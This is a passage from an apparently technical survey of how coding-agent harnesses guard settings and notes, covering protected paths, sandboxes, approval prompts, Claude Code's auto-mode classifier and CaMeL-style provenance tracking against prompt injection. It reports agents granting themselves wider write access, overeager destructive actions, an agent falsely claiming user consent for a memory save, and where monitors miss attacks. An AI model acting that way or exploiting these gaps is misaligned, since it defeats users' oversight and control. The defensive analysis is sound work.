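| Manual | Claude Code asks the user | Claude Code asks the user |
| `acceptEdits` | Goes through | Claude Code asks the user |
| `plan` | Waits until the user approves a plan | Goes to auto mode's classifier if that is available, otherwise to the user |
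| `auto` | Goes through | Goes to the classifier |
| `dontAsk` | Fails unless a rule already allows it | Fails |
| `bypassPermissions` | Goes through | Goes through |

As an exception to the table, protected writes are also allowed in planning sessions where the user has made `bypassPermissions` available. Anthropic recommends `bypassPermissions` only for isolated containers and virtual machines.

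Users can write "allow" rules to approve a kind of action in advance, but these rules have no effect on protected paths, because Claude Code checks the path first. When prompted about a write to `.claude`, the user can still approve all further writes to that folder until the session ends. This avoids repeated prompts during a long job on the settings, but the user doesn't see the later edits before they happen.

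### Read-only folders in Codex

By default, OpenAI's Codex can write to its workspace, the folder in which the user started it, except for some read-only folders. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists these as `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents`, along with everything in them. The last two hold settings and other files for agents. In some projects, `.git` is a small file that points to a folder elsewhere, and Codex then protects that folder too.

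Here the operating system enforces the rule. On macOS, Codex uses the built-in Seatbelt sandbox. On Linux, it uses bubblewrap, which gives a command its own view of the file system, with some folders mounted read-only. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that the limits also apply to any program a command starts, such as Git, a package manager or a test runner.

Windows had no ready-made equivalent that suited a coding agent. Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, recalls that Windows users of Codex had two poor options in September 2025. They could approve nearly every command, including ones that only read files, or they could let the agent do anything. OpenAI's first prototype of a sandbox limited writes as follows:

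1. A setup program creates an identity that exists only for the sandbox. Windows can grant permissions to this identity, although no person logs in with it.
2. The setup program gives the identity write access to the workspace and to any other folders the user has listed.
3. It explicitly denies the identity write access to `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents`.
4. Codex starts each command under a restricted token, a record of what the command may do. On every write, Windows then checks both that the user's own account has permission and that an identity on the token's short list does.

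The current version keeps this arrangement but runs commands under a separate Windows account, mainly so that a firewall can block their network access.

OpenAI's *Permissions* describes named profiles that let users make particular paths writable, read-only or unreadable. A profile based on the standard workspace profile keeps `.codex` read-only unless its author explicitly changes that. If the operating system can't enforce a profile, Codex refuses to run the command. OpenAI also warns users to treat writes to scripts, build steps and shell start-up files as sensitive, because another program may run them later, outside the sandbox. The PaX developers had the same concern about memory, and considered whether a page could become executable as well as whether it already was.

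### Confirmation in VS Code and PegasusAI Studio

Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, can ask before an agent edits a sensitive file. GitHub (2025) announced the feature in September as "an additional layer of safety". The user lists file patterns and chooses whether edits to matching files need approval. An example in Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes* automatically approves all edits except those to JSON files in `.vscode` folders and to files named `.env`, where programmers often keep passwords.

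Microsoft says this check applies to supported editing tools. It does not stop an agent from reading a file, and it does not cover every write by terminal commands and other tools. Users are not asked for approval under some settings, or when they have already saved an approval for the same file. For commands, Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* recommends a sandbox, which limits the files a command can reach even after the user has approved the command. Microsoft still labels that sandbox a preview on macOS and Linux, and experimental on Windows.

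PegasusAI Studio, a website where scientists use coding agents to build and run large computations on shared computers, lists the folders that agents may edit without confirmation, rather than the files that need it. Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026) report in *Pegasus AI Studio* that agents may edit a user's workflow and data folders without asking, but must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory. They give the reason that a write without confirmation to a shell profile or to the agent's own configuration could change what the agent has permission to do. The developers added this rule after trying the system in practice.

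With this default, nobody has to think of every sensitive file in advance. A new settings file outside the two kinds of folder is covered as soon as it appears. The agent also has to ask about harmless files there, but this is tolerable for scientists who do nearly all their work in the exempt folders.

The free folders contain both code and data. A workflow is a program, and the agent may rewrite it freely, but it always needs the user's confirmation to submit the workflow to run on the shared computers. In one case, two attempts to reproduce the first image of a black hole failed because parts of the required software were missing. With the user's approval, the agent rebuilt them and submitted the job again. All 55 steps then succeeded, less than an hour after the first failure, so the approvals evidently didn't delay the repair much. However, Studio's users have mostly been its own developers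 and their collaborators, and these case studies don't test the rules against an attack.

### Three strengths of enforcement

Suppose the owner of the bicycle shop wants the agent never to change its settings file. The owner could write this in the agent's instructions, have the harness check for it, or have the operating system make the file read-only:

| Strength | What applies the rule | When it applies | Documented example |
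|---|---|---|---|
| Request in the prompt | The model | Whenever the model takes account of it | A sentence in CLAUDE.md |
| Check in the harness | The program that carries out the model's tool calls | When the model requests an action the check covers | Claude Code's protected paths, VS Code's file patterns |
| Refusal by the operating system | The system that controls access to files | When any program in the sandbox tries to write | Codex's read-only folders |

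A request may work almost every time with a good model, but it is just more text in the context. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026), which describes how to hide part of a research program from a coding agent, says that an instruction file can state the rule but "enforces nothing". Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* has a similar warning: "Instructions guide the model; they aren't an enforcement boundary."

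A check in the harness is firmer. Anthropic writes, "Permission rules are enforced by Claude Code, not by the model." Users also can't change the permission mode by asking Claude in the chat. They have to use the program's own controls, so text in the conversation can't directly change the setting.

An instruction can be weaker or stronger depending on where the user puts it. In auto mode, if a user tells Claude not to push code to a shared repository, the classifier treats this as a reason to block the push. But Claude Code doesn't store the instruction as a rule. The classifier reads it from the conversation at each check, so it can be lost when the harness shortens a long conversation. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic advises adding a "deny" rule, which Claude Code applies in every mode.

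A harness check still has to recognise the action it is checking. This is easy for an editing tool, whose input includes the path, but harder for a shell command, which can start other programs. Claude Code checks some of the ways a command can write to a file, including output redirection, and applies the protected paths to those. Anthropic directs users to its sandbox for limits that don't depend on how a command is worded. It explains that in the sandbox, the operating system applies the limits to every program a command starts.

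Anthropic also offers a separate sandbox that can enclose all of Claude Code. Anthropic says that, even if the user configures nothing, the sandbox blocks writes to shell start-up files, Git's hooks, the list of tool servers and the folders for Claude's custom commands and agents. Users can therefore protect the same kinds of file with both a check in the harness and a block enforced by the operating system.

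A useful test of whether a technical measure outside the model can refuse an action is whether it still works when the program it restricts doesn't cooperate. OpenAI's first Windows prototype tried to block network access by changing settings that programs normally check before connecting. Wiesen calls this "only advisory" because a program could ignore the settings, and some well-meaning programs would. OpenAI replaced this method with firewall rules.

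Even when the operating system blocks a write, the protection depends on who can turn it off. For example, a user can run Codex without a sandbox. At OpenAI, administrators can set requirements that users can't override, and the published example permits only the read-only and workspace modes (OpenAI, 2026). The shop's owner is both user and administrator, so the shop's protection depends on the owner leaving it on.

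Refusing writes is the strongest method, but it isn't always the most suitable, because it blocks good edits to the settings along with bad ones. An owner who has asked the agent to fix a setting would have to lift the protection or make the change by hand. Asking the owner for approval is more convenient for files that legitimately change now and then. NanoClaw combines the two methods.

### Protecting one setting at a time

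A settings file may contain both harmless preferences and the limits on the agent, so protecting the whole file can be too blunt. *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (2026) compares prohibitions in a prompt with a check that the harness makes when the agent tries to change a setting. The version of the check in the experiments protects six settings:

- the folders in which the agent's file tools may write
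- the people who may send the agent messages
- the network address at which the agent's program accepts requests
- the source of the token that authenticates those requests
- the commands that the agent may not run
- whether the agent may make changes after reading untrusted content

The agent can change all the others. For the last item on the list, the harness blocks only the value that would turn the safeguard off.

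When the harness refuses a change, it returns an explanation written for the model. One explanation describes an agent that was supposed to create a file, but gave itself write access to the user's whole home directory and then wrote there. This can happen without an attacker, because wider access may simply look like the next step in the task. The explanation for the list of senders concerns outsiders, whose messages might persuade the agent to extend the list if it could.

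This precision is possible because each setting has a name and a fixed effect. The harness itself reads the setting and can determine what a new value would permit. The shop's `customer-notes.md` has no such settings.

### What a file's location can settle

A location rule can control who may write to a file. If the operating system prevents the agent from changing the script that sends replies, the owner knows that any change to it came from another source. This helps even in the case of the unwanted invoices, because the owner can immediately rule out the script and look in the notes, which the agent can edit.

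The harness's developers know which files it loads at the start of a session, so they can also apply the rule to all of them. This is worth doing because loaded text reaches the model every time, whereas a note in a separate store may have no effect. Protection guarantees only that the agent hasn't changed the files. A line in a protected AGENTS.md can still go out of date, as in Xu and Wu's experiment, and read-only permission would keep it there until a person fixed it.

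We can't tell from location which other files a model will take guidance from. Git reads its settings from known places, and a customer's email has no effect on them unless a program copies it there. An agent has no comparable set of known places. Depending on the task, it might take guidance from a README, a web page, a code comment or a customer's email. Write-protecting every such file would cover nearly everything the agent reads, including the files it is supposed to edit.

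*The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* illustrates the difficulty with an example that involves reading files instead of writing them. The compiler has to read certain files to build the program, but the agent that starts the compiler must not see them. None of the four protection mechanisms that the paper considers can distinguish the compiler opening a file from the agent opening it. The two operations differ only in why the file is opened and where its contents go next. The compiler turns them into machine code on the same computer, while the agent's harness puts them into a model's context.

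In the bicycle shop, the same program opens `customer-notes.md` whether the agent is counting customers who want PDFs or answering an email, so the permissions can only allow both reads or forbid both. Forbidding them guarantees protection because an agent can't follow instructions in a file it can't read. A Codex profile can make files such as `.env` unreadable for this reason. This works for passwords, which the agent seldom needs to see, but not for notes, which it needs to read for its work.

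### The cost for agents that keep notes

Location rules are least inconvenient when people write the guidance and the agent writes something else, but one file often holds both. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) describes AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md as both persistent memory for coding agents and lists of rules, and notes that an agent can write the first version of AGENTS.md itself. Making such a file read-only prevents the agent from changing the rules, but also from recording that a test command has changed or a folder has moved.

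A confirmation prompt would let the agent keep updating the file, but it would interrupt someone for each note. In an unattended run, there may be nobody to ask. In Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode, a write to a protected path fails, so anything the agent was supposed to save there would be lost.

PegasusAI Studio avoids much of this conflict by having its maintainers, rather than the agents, manage the guidance. They keep one central collection of skills, examples and known problems. A small program for each type of agent turns the collection into the files that the agent loads, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, and writes them to the user's home directory, which is outside the folders that agents may edit without asking. Running the program again makes the files match the central version, and an administrator can return to an earlier version if a change causes problems.

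The arrangement also keeps the guidance consistent. In an earlier design, people maintained two copies by hand, and the copies diverged until they described different ways of packaging software. Agents' discoveries can still reach later sessions. When the maintainers trace a repeated failure to its cause, they add the symptoms and remedy to the collection, and every user's agents receive them.

This suits a research facility, where many people run into the same problems and someone has the job of writing down the answers. The delay matters less there, because a lesson about a misconfigured cluster will probably still be true next month. It would suit the shop only for general rules, such as how to handle refunds. Ms Hale's preference concerns one person and is useful within days. If the owner had to enter every such detail by hand, an agent that takes notes would have little point.

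## People and classifiers as approvers of agent actions

Write protection covers a short list of known files. For everything else an agent does, a person or a program has to decide case by case, and developers first gave this job to the user. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, called human approval of risky actions the best defence then available against prompt injection. If a model wanted to send or delete an email, the program around it should ask the user first. Willison also expected this to fail, because people who have to approve everything learn to click "OK" as fast as they can. (The same post proposed a design with two models, one of which never reads untrusted text.)

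Many developers adopted approval prompts, and the prediction has largely come true. Users of Claude Code approve almost every request, and in a large test people missed most of the dangerous commands. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode caught far more of these commands. But the test used clearly harmful commands, and a line in a notes file is seldom so obviously harmful.

### The tester study

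Anthropic published the test in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

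The testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also gives the number of disagreements, from which the other figures follow:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

A system that required approval from both a tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same.

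Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers weren't working on their own code and had no files of their own to lose, so they may have clicked through prompts faster than a developer would at work. Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it still missed 11% of the commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety results.

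People did better in a smaller independent study. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny actions proposed by an agent. Those who saw an ordinary approval prompt refused 45% of the unsafe actions, more than three times the share in Anthropic's test. However, reviewing was the volunteers' only task, and they made just 12 decisions each. Half of the proposals were also unsafe, which gave them much more reason to stay alert than an owner who sees one dangerous request in a thousand.

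In everyday use, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. This doesn't prove they are careless, because most requests are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. There is clearer evidence that many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule to approve some shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. So for many users, the realistic alternative to a classifier is no review.

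### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous. The agent may be overeager and go beyond what the user wanted, make an honest mistake about what an action will affect, follow an injected instruction, or pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly for overeagerness and honest mistakes, since it had real examples of both. In one example, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent started deleting branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the local copies.

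Most actions never reach the classifier. As Anthropic documented the process in September 2026, Claude Code takes these steps in order:

1. It applies the user's own rules, which may allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. It sets aside very broad "allow" rules, such as one for all Python commands, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit those in the working directory, with a few exceptions such as writes to protected paths.
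3. It sends everything else to the classifier, including most shell commands, requests to websites and edits outside the working directory.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic includes the second step so that routine coding doesn't have to wait for a classifier, and because users can review edits inside the project through version control. The rule is based on location, so unlike Every's list, it lets changes to source code through as readily as changes to notes. If the bicycle shop's folder were the working directory, the line about sending a PDF "with every reply" would go through without a check, and so would the same change to the script that sends replies.

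For the actions it reviews, the classifier receives the user's messages, the project's CLAUDE.md and the agent's tool calls, apart from simple lookups. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, because an agent could talk the classifier into a bad decision by claiming, for instance, that the user had already agreed. It also withholds the results of tool calls, such as the contents of files and web pages, because an attacker's text would appear there.

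Wang and colleagues, who reviewed 21 production agent systems, objected that the same attack may fool both an agent and the model guarding it. Withholding tool results from the classifier is a sensible answer, because text that has misled the agent can't directly mislead a classifier that never receives it. A separate program scans tool results for signs of an attack and, if it finds any, adds a warning to the agent's context.

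The classifier can't determine where the details of an action came from. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels a particular job number, the classifier can't distinguish a number the agent looked up from one it invented. Anthropic accepts this drawback. When it also gave the classifier the agent's explanations and the tool results, the classifier did worse on overeager actions, perhaps because a shorter record is easier to judge.

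The same gap would matter if the shop's harness used a classifier like this one to check edits to the notes. The classifier would receive the new line and the owner's instructions, but not the emails from Ms Hale and two other customers, so it could not detect that the agent had turned three people's requests into a rule for everyone.

### The classifier's errors

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no and errs on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the model considers the same information again and reasons about it before deciding. In March 2026, Anthropic published these error rates:

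| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Attempts to leak data missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets a larger share of dangerous actions through. Because the 17% comes from only 52 real cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

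In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's prompt, but every fix it found did more harm than good. A careful person might ask what the user meant, but the classifier has to use the messages it already has.

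Anthropic describes auto mode as a large improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all checks, but arguably worse for anyone who reviews every action carefully. In August, the company still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

The classifier appears to have improved since March. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic used the successful ones to improve the classifier. Its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%, and it improved on a set that Anthropic never had access to.

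Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the tester study, because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. They found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported for ordinary work, partly because the classifier doesn't check edits inside the project.

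### How developers approve

Two independent studies from autumn 2026 asked developers how they review permission requests. In one, *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but said that after many similar requests, "I stopped caring". Another said they had sometimes been too close to a deadline to read the requests at all.

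These are self-reports, and the tester study suggests that some people overestimate how careful they are. Still, about three quarters said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and nearly two thirds said the same of unexpected requests.

In a survey of 203 developers, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026) found little sign that those who review code carefully are also more careful about approving agents' actions. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. The difference could be due to chance.

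Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained when the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users probably hear about more incidents and face more prompts. The survey can't show cause and effect, but it gives little reason to hope that warning users will make them better reviewers.

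Developers who gave agents more freedom also tended to approve more actions unread. Salerno and colleagues conclude from habits like these that a tool shouldn't treat repeated approval as a sign that the user wants the same decision in future, because the user may just be tired or in a hurry. The shop owner's approval of 40 edits to the notes is therefore a poor reason to let the next one through automatically.

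### Reports of damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026, across 13 harnesses. ("YOLO mode" is a nickname for running an agent with automatic approval of everything.) Some reports describe real damage, and others attacks or weaknesses that could cause it. The most common harm was overwriting files, followed by deleting them and leaking secrets.

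User approval was part of the problem in 105 reports. In 80 of them the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't contain enough information for a sensible decision (some reports fall into both groups). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the damage was permanent. In 68% of the reports that mention the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

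These figures don't show how often agents cause damage, because people are more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a session in which nothing went wrong. They are better evidence of how approval fails. Users had switched approval off, or had approved a command without being able to tell what it would do.

The reports also describe users who lost work they hadn't yet committed to git, so version control doesn't always make edits inside a project safe.

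### Whether fewer prompts help

Requiring approval less often, as a logic/data policy does, helps only if the policy still requires it for the edits that matter. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested standing rules with 113 people who had no software background. Each supervised the same simulated day, in which an agent took 18 actions, seven of them beyond what the user had asked for.

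One group approved or refused each action, and another left the decisions to a model. A third group set rules in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

The rules reduced prompts from 18 to about 11, but people in that group blocked the least overreach. Their blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than with approval of every action and 14.5 points lower than with the model. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. Participants approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group.

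In Yan's study, people who judged every action did at least as well as the model, unlike the testers in Anthropic's study. Yan's participants had only 18 decisions to make, and the harmful actions were everyday ones, such as reading private messages, rather than dangerous commands. A classifier's advantage over a person probably depends a good deal on how long the person has been reviewing requests and how technical the requests are.

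*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) uses a simulation to compare policies for when to ask for approval, and reaches a similar conclusion about the number of prompts. The simulation assumes that each prompt in a session makes a user more likely to approve the next one. Fewer prompts helped only when the remaining ones concerned the actions that mattered. A rule based on path would spare the bicycle shop's owner most prompts, including the one about "every reply".

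The simulation also included an agent that saved something to memory and claimed the user had asked for it. The save succeeded under every design because the policy allowed such saves without asking for approval. This is a problem for schemes that treat a user's request as approval, as Shipper's guide does. Such schemes should have the harness check the user's own messages for the request instead of relying on the agent's account.

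### Reviewing edits

An edit to a file is in one respect the easiest action to review. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shall We Approve?* that the request contains the change itself, whereas a shell command may run code that the reviewer never sees. In their example, `make clean` deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, because a separate file determines what the command does.

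Inspecting diffs seems to make developers more careful. In the survey of 203 developers, those who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four kinds of risky action without reading them, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. But 69% of the developers agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with what agents write, and about half found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible.

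A note in ordinary English looks even more plausible. A skilled reviewer of source code can use the diff and the rules of the language to work out most of what the program will do differently. No such rules connect a note to the agent's replies, so the shop's owner has to guess. A classifier's verdict on the same diff would also be a guess, though fatigue wouldn't affect it.

Approvers also tend to scrutinize writes and let reads through. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access, and auto mode allows most reads without a check. This makes sense for protecting files, since reading a file doesn't damage it, but a stored note takes effect when the agent reads it. Asking the owner to approve each read wouldn't help much, because the request would show little more than the name `customer-notes.md`, and an agent that had to ask before checking its notes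 would be nearly useless.

### Reviewing plans

People are much more willing to object to plans than to individual permission requests. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent studies the task and proposes what to do before it edits anything. Users reject 39% of these plans and 3% of permission requests.

A plan appears once per task, is written in ordinary language, and describes how the job will be done, which the user cares about. It is also easy to reject, because the user can ask for changes or edit it directly. These advantages probably explain much of the difference. But a user who rejects a plan may just prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't show that people would notice a dangerous step in a plan more often than a dangerous command.

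Approving a plan also doesn't approve each action that follows. The user chooses whether to continue in auto mode or review the edits one by one, and the rules of that mode then govern what the agent does. Some practitioners told Salerno and colleagues in interviews that their agents had stayed within their permissions but done more than the task required, such as changing other projects in the same workspace.

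A plan would be a good place for the shop owner to settle what kinds of note the agent should keep. The owner might read "record each customer's preferences and any general patterns" and strike out the last four words. This would be a clear decision, made once, and the owner wouldn't need to know anything about files. But the edit would only be an instruction, so the agent could still record a general pattern in its notes while answering an email, believing that this was helpful.

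### Reviewing effects

Several recent designs show the approver an action's expected effects as well as the request. Hossain and colleagues studied actions that look harmless until someone considers the earlier steps. In one case, a user lets an agent send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. The agent copies the full invoices into a file called report.csv and asks to send it. The tool, the recipient and the file name are acceptable, so an ordinary approval prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

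They compared four versions of the prompt, each with 20 people:

| What the reviewer received | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact input to the tool as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
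| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The statement of the effect appeared to help further, but with so few participants that difference could be due to chance. The statement did not help where the harm depended on a chain of steps. Reviewers also took about twice as long as with an ordinary prompt, which matters if an agent requests approval dozens of times a day.

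For the line in the shop's notes, such a statement might read: "This note will load in every session. It is based on emails from three customers about their own invoices." A program that tracked where text came from could produce both sentences without understanding the note. The owner would then have a good chance of noticing that three requests had become a rule for everyone. The program could not predict that the agent will attach an invoice when someone asks about opening hours, because that depends on how the model reads the note.

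*Shall We Approve?* presents Caper, a system that finds out the effect of a shell command by running it:

1. Caper saves a copy of the agent's isolated workspace, which has no network access.
2. It runs the command there and records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it tried to make.
3. A separate model compares a short report of these effects with the user's task.
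4. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the saved copy and gives the agent the reason.

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a tool that looked harmless secretly deleted or overwrote files. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the tasks with Caper. It occurred in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems, most of which judge only the text of a request or command. Caper blocked 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. When the approving model received a prediction of the effects instead of a record of them, it prevented some harm but blocked too many harmless commands.

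This method works because a command does most of its damage when it runs. If the shop's agent added its line to the notes with a shell command, Caper would report that one file had gained one line. That would be accurate but no more informative than a diff, because no session would have read the line yet. To observe a note's effect, the harness has to run the agent with it, as in the trial on old mail. The owner can then review the changed replies instead of the note.

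The owner wouldn't have to approve each edit separately. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds all of an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts or discards them. The agent can also inspect and undo its own changes. In 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three the changes were still waiting for the user's review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted users less.

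With a similar arrangement, the shop's owner could review the day's notes at closing time, along with a sample of the replies the notes would change. But if the agent can consult its new notes during the day, customers may already have received the unwanted invoices by the time the owner looks. If it can't, the arrangement has the same delay as the draft file.

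## Tracking where text came from: CaMeL and information flow control

People and classifiers judge an agent's action mostly by how it looks. A harness can also label each piece of text with its source and use the label to decide what the text may affect. The harness keeps these provenance labels outside the model, so nothing the model reads can change them. Systems that use them stop nearly every attack in published tests, but many ordinary tasks fail unless a person steps in. Labels are particularly useful for an agent's notes, because a label can stay attached to a sentence from a customer's email when the agent copies it into its notes and reads it again in next week's session.

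### The dual model pattern

Willison's 2023 dual LLM pattern divides an assistant's work between two language models and an ordinary program. The privileged model takes requests from the user and can call tools but never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The program, which Willison calls the controller, passes material between the two models.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model sends the controller commands to fetch the email, store it as `$VAR1` and have it summarised. The controller passes the text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `$VAR2`. The privileged model then sends a command to display `$VAR2`. It receives only the variable names, not the email or the summary, so an instruction hidden in the email never reaches a model that could act on it.

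The quarantined model may send an answer back directly only if it is a choice from a fixed list, such as "order" or "complaint", because the controller can check that it is on the list. Willison still called the design "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection.

### How CaMeL runs a request

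The pattern also had a gap that Willison had missed. Google DeepMind researchers described it in 2025 in the paper that introduced their system CaMeL, and Willison (2025) explains their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps without reading the notes. But the quarantined model has to find the address, and text planted in the notes could make it return a different one. The assistant would then follow the correct plan but send the document to the wrong person.

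CaMeL keeps the two models and adds an interpreter that tracks every value. Suppose the owner of the bicycle shop types, "Send Ms Hale's invoice to the address in her last email." The planning model turns this into a short program in a restricted version of Python, roughly like this:

```
email = get_last_email("Ms Hale")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the address for the invoice", email)
invoice = get_invoice("Ms Hale")
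send_email(to=address, attachment=invoice)
```

The interpreter then runs the program:

1. It fetches the email and labels it as text from the inbox, which outsiders can write.
2. It has the quarantined model find the address, and accepts only an answer in the form of an email address. Since the address comes from the email, it gets the same label.
3. It fetches the invoice from the shop's own records and labels it accordingly.
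4. Before sending, it checks the shop's policy for `send_email`, which requires a trusted recipient. If the address is on the owner's list of known addresses, the email goes out. Otherwise the interpreter stops and asks the owner.

A forged email would not change the program's four lines, because the planning model wrote them before anyone opened the message. Parameterised queries are safe for the same reason. The forged text could still change the address, which the check in the fourth step is meant to catch. If a program contains branches, untrusted text can influence which one runs, but it cannot add new ones.

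The check would also interrupt the owner if Ms Hale really had changed her address. A genuine new address and a forged one have the same label, since both came from the inbox.

### The cost in completed tasks

Several research groups have run CaMeL on the prompt injection benchmark AgentDojo. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, tested it with its policies on and nobody available to approve anything, so any action that CaMeL would have referred to the user simply failed:

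| Agent's model | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed, no defence | Ordinary tasks completed, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 0.2% | 82.7% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 28.3% | 0.4% | 87.0% | 40.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.3% | 0.0% | 29.8% | 26.5% |

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar run, in which none of 629 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks.

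CaMeL completes fewer tasks partly because of its policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on the policy checks halves the number of AgentDojo banking tasks CaMeL completes. The rest of the loss occurs because the planning model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing that output. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to add a full description of each tool's output format before CaMeL worked reasonably well. When they ran it without security policies on professional tasks shared by several agents, completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

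Better models will probably reduce the planning overhead further, but they can't make an address from a stranger's email trustworthy, so someone will still have to approve it.

### Labels in FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), is a more flexible design based on a 1970s method for tracking data through computer systems. Every piece of data has an integrity label, "trusted" or "untrusted", and a confidentiality label, "public" or "secret". Text that the agent derives from several sources gets the stricter label of each kind, so a summary of a trusted price list and an untrusted email is untrusted.

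A label can also be a set of people. The integrity label then lists everyone who might have written part of the text, and the confidentiality label everyone who may read it. If the agent derives $z$ from $x$ and $y$, then

$$\text{writers}(z) = \text{writers}(x) \cup \text{writers}(y)$$

$$\text{readers}(z) = \text{readers}(x) \cap \text{readers}(y)$$

Suppose Ms Hale and another customer, Mr Lund, each email the bicycle shop, and only the sender and the owner may read each email. Text in a summary of both emails could have come from either customer, and only the owner may read the summary.

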